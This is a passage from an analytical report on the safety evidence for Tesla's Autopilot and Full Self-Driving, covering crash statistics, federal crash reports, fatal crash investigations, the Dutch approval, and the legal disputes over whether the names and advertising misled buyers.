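The European results look better but are based on few crashes. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that customers using FSD had 12 collisions in 102 million kilometres, a rate 4.1 times lower than that of Teslas driven by hand with active safety features. When the two are compared on the same mix of highways and other roads, the rate is about 3.4 times lower. With so few collisions, random variation alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about two to more than six. Tesla's July figure, based on 65 million kilometres, was 5.2.

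### The 40% figure from 2017

Tesla's most widely quoted crash statistic came from the government. When NHTSA closed its investigation PE16-007 in January 2017, it reported that Teslas had 1.3 airbag crashes per million miles before they received Autosteer and 0.8 afterwards, a fall of almost 40%. Tesla cited the figure after the Mountain View crash in 2018. NHTSA then said it had not assessed how effective Autosteer was.

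The comparison covered periods before and after Autosteer was installed, whether or not drivers had it on at the time. Tesla had also added emergency braking through a software update in early 2015, some months before Autosteer, so some of the "before" miles were driven in cars that did not yet have emergency braking.

Quality Control Systems, a statistical consultancy, sued to obtain the data and published a reanalysis in 2019. Most of the 43,781 cars were missing some mileage data from before or after Autosteer was installed. Leaving out miles but counting the crashes inflates the crash rate. If a car travelled 10,000 miles before Autosteer but NHTSA had recorded only 4,000, any crash in that period would count two and a half times as heavily as it should.

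Only 5,714 cars had complete mileage data, and their crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles. NHTSA's data therefore could not support the 40% claim. The increase does not show that Autosteer caused crashes, because these cars were a small and possibly unusual part of the fleet.

### Why the evidence for emergency braking is stronger

Emergency braking is easier to study because it is on nearly all the time. Drivers don't turn it on only for easy roads, so researchers can compare cars that have it with similar cars that don't.

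In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS used police-reported crashes in 22 states to compare the same models with and without optional collision warning and emergency braking. Cars with warning alone ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often, and cars with both systems did so 50% less often.

A much larger study in January 2025 had almost the same result. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool their data with NHTSA, matched 98 million vehicles to police crash records. Emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes by 49%. The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015–17 to 52% for 2021–23, which suggests the systems have improved. Tesla did not take part, so the result covers only other makers' cars.

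The benefit for pedestrians was smaller. The partnership found a 9% reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle. An earlier study by Cicchino found a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, but no effect in the dark without street lights or when the car was turning. All four cars AAA tested in 2019 also failed in these conditions, so the track tests are consistent with the crash records.

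In 2024, IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute published studies of partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars, based on insurance claims and police-reported crashes. They found benefits from crash avoidance features but no convincing evidence that adding partial automation reduced crashes further.

A lack of evidence in these studies does not prove that partial automation has no effect. Researchers usually know whether a car has the system, but not whether it was on. In Tesla's 2025 tables, FSD on the newer hardware accounts for only 7% of all miles. If it halved crashes on those miles, the fleet's total would fall by about 3.5%, which an insurance study could easily miss. For the same reason, Koopman's observation that Teslas have unimpressive injury claim records is weak evidence about whether FSD works.

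Tesla's own tables also cannot isolate the effect of emergency braking. Teslas with active safety features had 57% fewer major collisions per mile than those without. But rear-end crashes make up only about 30% of all crashes, so halving them would reduce the total by about 15%. Lane keeping and other features may reduce it further, but the cars without active safety features are mainly early Model S and X cars, and much of the gap probably comes from their age and their drivers.

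### What a federal crash report contains

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which partial automation was on within 30 seconds of impact, including those in which someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle was towed. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the reports, nearly 4,000 in all, according to Lambert's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026).

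The public copy of a Tesla report gives the city, month, time, model, type of road and speed before the crash. It also states whether Tesla has verified that assistance was engaged. Tesla redacts the narrative and the software version, among other things, whereas GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

The order does not require companies to report mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports alone. If one maker files 200 reports for two billion assisted miles and another files 20 for 100 million, the first has ten times as many reports but half the crash rate. Tesla's cars also send crash data automatically, while a maker whose cars do not may learn of a crash only when somebody complains. A ranking by number of reports would therefore penalise companies for collecting better data and for having customers who use assistance more.

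Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Tesla drivers had a record 236 reported crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Electrek conceded that more driving produces more crashes even when a system is becoming safer, and that the rate per mile could be falling.

Motorhead argues that crashes are rising. From January to September 2026, Tesla reported 414 airbag crashes on city and other non-highway roads, up 186% in a year, and 536 on highways, up 160%. More city driving, which is riskier, may explain part of the increase. The share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 reports. The federal crash count also includes Autopilot, while Tesla's published mileage covers FSD, so dividing the crashes by those miles gives a misleading rate.

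Those percentages imply about 350 airbag crashes in the first nine months of 2025, and Tesla's European evidence lists 382 major FSD collisions over ten months of that year. The two totals cover slightly different cars and crashes, but they are close enough to suggest that Tesla did not leave large numbers of reported crashes out of its statistics. Any crash Tesla never learned of could be missing from both.

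### Fatal crashes identified in autumn 2026

Starting in late August 2026, Lambert matched Tesla's redacted reports to fatal crashes covered in local news by comparing times, places, models and outcomes. His first matches included the two cars that stopped on freeways. In most of these cases, the public had not known that driver assistance was involved.

In July 2025, a 2019 Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man in another car (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*). Tesla listed the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged", but the fields that might show whether it was Autopilot or FSD are redacted. Autopilot does not stop for stop signs unless the owner has bought further features, so if the car was on Autopilot, stopping was the driver's job. If it was on FSD, the software should have stopped the car too.

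In the March 2026 crash in Batavia, Illinois, a 2026 Model Y turned left at 24 mph across the path of an oncoming pickup, and a passenger in the Tesla died. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, reasons that the car was probably on FSD, because Autopilot cannot turn at a junction. But the driver could have taken over to make the turn, and Lambert acknowledges that nobody outside Tesla knows who made it. Tesla has video and recorded data from the car that could show this, and whether emergency braking activated.

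Two other cars left the road. In August 2026, a 2021 Model Y crossed a median in Vineland, New Jersey, and killed the 68-year-old driver of an oncoming SUV, according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026). Another 2021 Model Y left an Alabama highway in a crash that killed a 29-year-old mother, according to *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother* (Lambert, 2026). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported that the investigation had identified three more fatal crashes by mid-November.

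"Engaged" does not mean that the software caused a crash, or even that it was driving. In 30 seconds, a car at 65 mph covers almost 900 metres, and a driver has plenty of time to take over and make a mistake. Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which a remote human operator was driving, according to the narratives, but Tesla had still marked the system "Verified Engaged".

The matched crashes show that people have died in cars while driver assistance was on or shortly after it was on, and that police and reporters often did not know it had been in use. They can't show how often such deaths happen per mile, or whether the same drivers would have crashed without assistance.

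### The sealed Dutch approval file

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026, and other EU countries have relied on that approval. According to Popa, RDW withheld its safety review as a commercial secret at Tesla's request.

Alvarez reports that RDW examined 1.8 million kilometres of driving data and more than 1,000 test runs for its review. It also analysed 24 million kilometres driven by Dutch customers and said these had passed "without relevant incidents". At the rate in Tesla's own European figures, one would expect about three major collisions over that distance, so the significance of RDW's statement depends largely on what it considers relevant.

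Tesla deserves credit for publishing an unusually detailed evidence page, but it wrote the page to support its own application. Unless RDW publishes its review, outsiders cannot tell which of Tesla's claims RDW tested itself, what weaknesses it found or why it accepted them. The EU may vote on wider approval on December 15, so this is a poor time to keep RDW's reasoning secret. RDW could publish its test results, pass criteria and unresolved concerns without revealing software details.

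### Data for a fair comparison

In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to collect mileage, the number of cars in use, crash severity, road type and driving conditions. They also want companies to disclose the methods behind their safety claims. NHTSA has described its reporting order as an early warning of defects rather than a means of comparing companies. That is a reasonable purpose, but it means nobody outside the companies can check the crash rates they advertise.

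Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, offers a partial model. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), all Waymo researchers, used police reports and mileage from Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas to calculate crash rates for people driving ordinary passenger vehicles. They separated freeways from surface streets and grouped crashes by severity and type. Waymo has a commercial interest in the result, but it publishes its methods so others can check them. Tesla could use similar benchmarks that also account for the car's age and equipment.

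Tesla should also report deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so at that rate the 4.4 billion FSD miles in Tesla's early 2026 figures would have involved about 53 deaths. Highway driving and newer cars would lower the expected number, but the mileage is large enough for a useful comparison.

Even detailed matching cannot fully correct for drivers choosing when to use FSD, but an experiment could. Tesla could recruit a million American owners without FSD, give a random half of them two free months of it, and count every major collision in both halves, whether or not FSD was on. If each car travelled 1,000 miles a month, the half without FSD would have about 507 collisions at Tesla's 2025 rate. If the other half used FSD for 30% of their miles and it halved their collision rate on those miles, they would have about 431. Chance alone would produce a gap that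 large only about once in 75 such experiments.

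## Whether the names and advertising misled buyers

In October 2016 Tesla posted a film on its website of one of its cars driving itself. According to the voice-over, the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Tesla's manuals, by contrast, make the driver responsible at all times for watching the road and stopping the car.

Whether Tesla misled people depends partly on which message they believed and partly on which promise is in dispute. Tesla has advertised both what its cars can do now and what they will be able to do later, and a warning to supervise the current software doesn't correct a false promise about the future.

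### How Tesla made the 2016 film

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described the filming in 2022 testimony in a lawsuit over the Mountain View crash. The car followed a route that Tesla had mapped in detail, from a house in Menlo Park to its offices in Palo Alto. Drivers took control during practice runs, and a test car hit a fence while the team was trying to show it parking itself. Elluswamy said Tesla intended the film to show what it could build rather than what customers could buy at the time.

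Viewers of the film could not tell how many failed runs the crew had left out. The same is true of the demonstrations that Tesla's critics have staged.

A group of Tesla buyers sued over the film itself, but a federal judge dismissed that claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025) explains that the buyers had not alleged that the film's description was false, since the car was driving itself. The film also gave no date by which customers would have the feature. The ruling settles only a narrow legal point, and the film's line about legal reasons is still hard to reconcile with Elluswamy's account, because the practice runs had needed a driver for practical reasons too.

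### Tesla's warnings and the meaning of "autopilot"

Tesla's main defence is that it repeatedly tells buyers to supervise the system. In the buyers' suit, it pointed to manuals, contracts and other documents that describe the technology as driver assistance. An owner who has heard the car's attention alerts for a year has little reason to think that Tesla considers supervision optional.

Appeals judges accepted a similar argument in a separate suit by Tesla investors. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that the company had said its technology needed a "fully attentive driver". The judges therefore took Musk to mean that a driver is safer with the technology than without it. But the investors were pension and benefit funds, which are more likely than car buyers to read a company's caveats closely.

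Tesla's defenders add that "autopilot" never meant a pilot could leave. An aircraft's autopilot can hold a course and altitude while the crew remains responsible, which is a fair parallel to Autosteer and cruise control. However, pilots are trained to use autopilot, and at cruising altitude they usually have much longer than a driver to deal with a problem. Most car buyers have never flown a plane, so a pilot's understanding of the word is weak evidence of theirs. The comparison also doesn't apply to the name "Full Self-Driving".

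### What people infer from the names

In a 2019 survey, IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about five partial automation systems, giving the systems' names but not their makers. Asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. About 6% thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

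That is good evidence that the name raises expectations among the public, but weaker evidence about owners, who have read the screens and experienced the car's mistakes. Autopilot was already famous by 2019, so some respondents may have been recalling news stories or Musk's promises.

In a later IIHS survey of about 600 people who regularly used one of three systems, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The name "Autopilot" can't be the whole explanation, because overconfidence was more common among users of General Motors' Super Cruise. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may affect their confidence more than any name does.

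In a 2020 experiment, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the motoring club's research arm, briefed two groups on the same system. One briefing called it "AutonoDrive" and stressed its abilities, while the other called it "DriveAssist" and said more about its limits. The "AutonoDrive" group expected more of the system. Because the name and the briefing changed together, the experiment shows that marketing as a whole affects expectations, but not how much the name contributes. Testing each name with each briefing would have separated the two effects.

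None of this shows that the name caused a particular crash. The Benavides jury heard the argument that "Autopilot" misleads, but its verdict does not show whether the jurors agreed.

### California's case against the names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, accused Tesla of advertising its cars as though they could drive themselves. Guessing Headlights' *Tesla faces a 90-day Ultimatum in California* dates the complaint to 2022, while the DMV dates its accusations to November 2023.

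The case concerned other advertising as well as the two names. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), from May 2021 Tesla also advertised a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". A buyer who read this beside a list of features for sale could easily take it as a description of the car, although Tesla could argue that "designed" describes an aim. No Tesla on sale could make trips in this way.

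Tesla's first answer was largely procedural. The Los Angeles Times article *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023) reported Tesla's argument that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had waited too long to object. Tesla also claimed a constitutional right to free speech. The delay may indicate how urgent the DMV thought the problem was, but it isn't evidence of what buyers understood. The free speech argument largely depends on whether the advertising was misleading, since American law gives misleading advertising little protection.

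Administrative law judge Juliet Cox heard the case over five days in Oakland in July 2025 (Liedtke, *California threatens Tesla with 30-day suspension of sales license*). She found both names misleading and wrote that Tesla's naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026).

Cox proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV adopted her findings on December 16, 2025, but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". On February 17, 2026, the department announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had stopped using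 "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| After the accusations of November 2023 | "Full Self-Driving Capability" becomes "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" |
| August 2024 | Tesla removes from its website the claim that its cars have the hardware for full self-driving |
| By February 17, 2026 | Tesla stops using "Autopilot" in its California marketing |
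| October 2026 | FSD becomes "Tesla Assisted Driving" on Tesla's European websites |

Tesla made the last change while it was seeking approval for the system in more European countries. The Dutch regulator stated when it approved the system in April 2026 that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla's American website still used the old name in October. Tesla's willingness to call the system "assisted driving" in Europe weakens any argument that no accurate name would sell. But a company may change a name simply to satisfy a regulator, so the change isn't an admission that the American name misleads.

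Tesla has also sued to overturn the California ruling. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* describes a complaint dated February 13, 2026, in which Tesla alleges that the department "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser. Tesla argues that the department never proved consumers had been misled. Electrek wondered why Tesla would fight a ruling it had already obeyed. One likely reason is that plaintiffs in other cases can quote the ruling while it stands.

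The answer to Tesla's point about proof depends on the legal test. If the test is only whether an advertisement is likely to mislead, a judge can compare its wording with what the car can do. If the test requires evidence that buyers were actually confused, the surveys become important, but most of them were about "Autopilot" rather than "Full Self-Driving".

### The buyers' class action

In early 2017, Thomas LoSavio paid Tesla $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and $3,000 for Full Self-Driving, two software packages on a new Model S. He claims he relied on promises that the car already had all the hardware it needed to drive itself and that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country.

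LoSavio's case is therefore about a future product. He could have understood in 2017 that he had to watch the road and still have paid for something Tesla could not deliver. Judge Rita Lin made this point about Tesla's warnings. She reasoned that the manuals described what the cars could do at the time and did not contradict the claim about hardware. She took the same view of Tesla's notice that the features awaited regulatory approval, because a buyer could believe that the hardware was ready and only the approval remained.

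In August 2025 Lin allowed LoSavio to represent thousands of other Californians who had paid for FSD. To represent them, LoSavio had to show that nearly all of them had probably seen the same statement. He did so for the hardware claim, which was on the Autopilot page of Tesla's website from October 2016 to August 2024. Tesla sells its cars directly and does not run traditional advertising, so Lin inferred that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on FSD would have read that page. LoSavio could not show the same for the cross-country promise, which Musk had made four times, once at a press conference and three times on Twitter.

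Tesla cited its web traffic in reply. In December 2019 more than 11 million people visited its site, but only about 14,000 (roughly one in 800) visited the Autopilot page. Lin answered that this was the wrong comparison because most visitors were not buying FSD. She was right, but the figures don't support her inference either. If 5,000 people bought FSD in a month when 14,000 viewed the page, all of the buyers might have seen it, or very few of them. Tesla's records of what customers viewed before ordering, or a survey of the buyers, would be better evidence.

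On October 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed her decision. The three judges held that the buyers had not shown that all class members saw the statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The buyers' lawyers said the panel had not fully appreciated how central the hardware claim was to Tesla's marketing. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that drivers have since asked the full court to clarify the standard and let the class claims go ahead.

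A class action can proceed only if the questions its members share outweigh those that differ between them. Whether the cars had adequate hardware is largely a shared question, but whether a given buyer read the hardware claim is an individual one, and the appeals court found too many such individual questions. It did not decide whether the claim was true. Even if many buyers never read the claim, it could still be false and have caused losses for those who did.

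The case is still pending, but a jury may never decide whether the claim is true. Lin had noted that few buyers would sue alone because each buyer's loss was small compared with the cost of a lawsuit.

Some of the evidence on that question is already public, and it is bad for Tesla. On a 2024 earnings call, Musk said of customers who had bought FSD that "we're going to have to upgrade people's hardware 3 computer", which came close to conceding that those cars lacked something they needed. The answer is less clear for newer cars. The buyers' engineering expert, Vince Socci, says that no version of the hardware has sensors that cope with bad weather, which would bring the argument over cameras into a consumer case.

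### The 15 statements in NHTSA's letter

NHTSA's letter of July 2, 2026, part of its inquiry into FSD crashes in poor visibility, lists 15 examples of what Tesla and Musk have told the public. For each one, NHTSA asks Tesla the same four questions:

- Is it accurate about what the system is designed to do?
- Is it accurate about what the system has done in testing or on the road?
- Does it imply more capability or automation than the system has?
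- Has Tesla revised or clarified it, or does it plan to?

These are questions about 15 claims, and NHTSA has not ruled that any of the claims is false. Tesla may have good answers to some of the questions. The table shows six of the claims.

| Source | Statement | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" | Reply to a driver's video of FSD in poor visibility |
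| Musk | "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" | Reply to a post that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight |
| Musk | "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" | Reply to a user asking whether he could text while using FSD |
| Musk | "Make your espresso on the road while your Tesla drives itself" | Shared with a video of a driver leaning back, legs crossed away from the pedals |
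| Tesla | FSD can react safely to strange situations, "no matter how rare" | Post about the miles its fleet drives |
| Tesla | "Drives for You" | Web page, with a footnote in smaller print that the driver must supervise |

The whiteout post may be literally true, since a car that gets through one snowstorm has driven in a whiteout. Safety depends on how fast the car can go and who must step in when it misses something. If blowing snow cut visibility to 20 metres and the road allowed braking at only 0.2 g, a car that reacted instantly to anything it saw at that distance could stop in time from about 20 mph. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react could stop in time only from about 14 mph, so above that speed even an attentive driver couldn't prevent a crash with something the car missed.

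Musk's answer about texting is the hardest to reconcile with Tesla's warnings. The user had asked what he was "able" to do, so Musk may have meant only that the car's monitoring would tolerate a phone in some traffic. Most readers would take his answer as permission to text. Texting while driving is unsafe even in light traffic, because a stopped truck or a pedestrian can appear on a quiet road, and it is illegal in most American states.

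In the espresso video, by NHTSA's description, the driver moves the seat back until the steering wheel is out of reach and says he could perhaps take a nap. Musk posted the video approvingly, and the driver in it could not do what Tesla's manual requires. Both points hold even if the video was a joke, as Tesla could say and many viewers would think.

The claim about rare situations is the most relevant to obstacle tests. Tesla's manual lists debris and unusual objects among the things FSD may not handle. Experience from billions of miles makes good responses to common hazards more likely, but it can't guarantee a safe response to a hazard the fleet has rarely or never encountered.

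"Drives for You" is a milder case because the footnote corrects it for anyone who reads that far, though a small-print correction is much less useful than an accurate headline. NHTSA also asks Tesla for any research on whether buyers' expectations match what FSD can do in poor visibility, and for a list of every activity drivers may do while using FSD. Tesla would find it hard to write a short, clear list consistent with both the manual and the espresso video.

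### How expectations affect crashes

Consumer law is mainly concerned with whether buyers got what they paid for, while NHTSA is concerned with safety. It writes that drivers in the nine visibility crashes "may have been unaware" that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was their job to step in. If so, their misunderstanding of the car contributed to the crashes.

Advertising doesn't have to mislead most drivers to be dangerous. Let b be the share who think they can safely look away, and suppose they fail to catch a fraction m₁ of the car's mistakes, while other drivers fail to catch a smaller fraction m₀. The share of mistakes that nobody catches is

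(1 − b) × m₀ + b × m₁

With invented figures of 2% for m₀ and 30% for m₁, the total is 3.4% if one driver in 20 is overconfident and 6.2% if advertising raises that to three in 20. Crashes from missed hazards would nearly double, even though 85% of drivers understood the warnings.

Tesla's repeated warnings are a better defence in a consumer case than in an argument about safety. A court may reasonably ask what an ordinary buyer would have understood, but the crashes may come disproportionately from the minority who misunderstood, including people who borrowed the car or bought it second-hand and never saw the order page. Pedestrians and people in other cars also bear some of the risk, and a disclaimer to the buyer does not protect them.

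Changing the system's name may not do much for drivers who already own the car, because thousands of uneventful miles give them a stronger reason to trust the system than its name does. The name is likely to matter more in a driver's first weeks, before they have learned where the system fails.

Tesla could test whether the name affects drivers' attention by randomly showing new owners who agree to take part either "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" or "Tesla Assisted Driving" on the screen, with identical software. The cabin camera could record how long each group looked away from the road over the first three months. If the two groups behaved alike, the name would matter mainly for its financial effect on people. If drivers looked away longer under "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)," Tesla would have a safety reason to drop that name in the United States as well.
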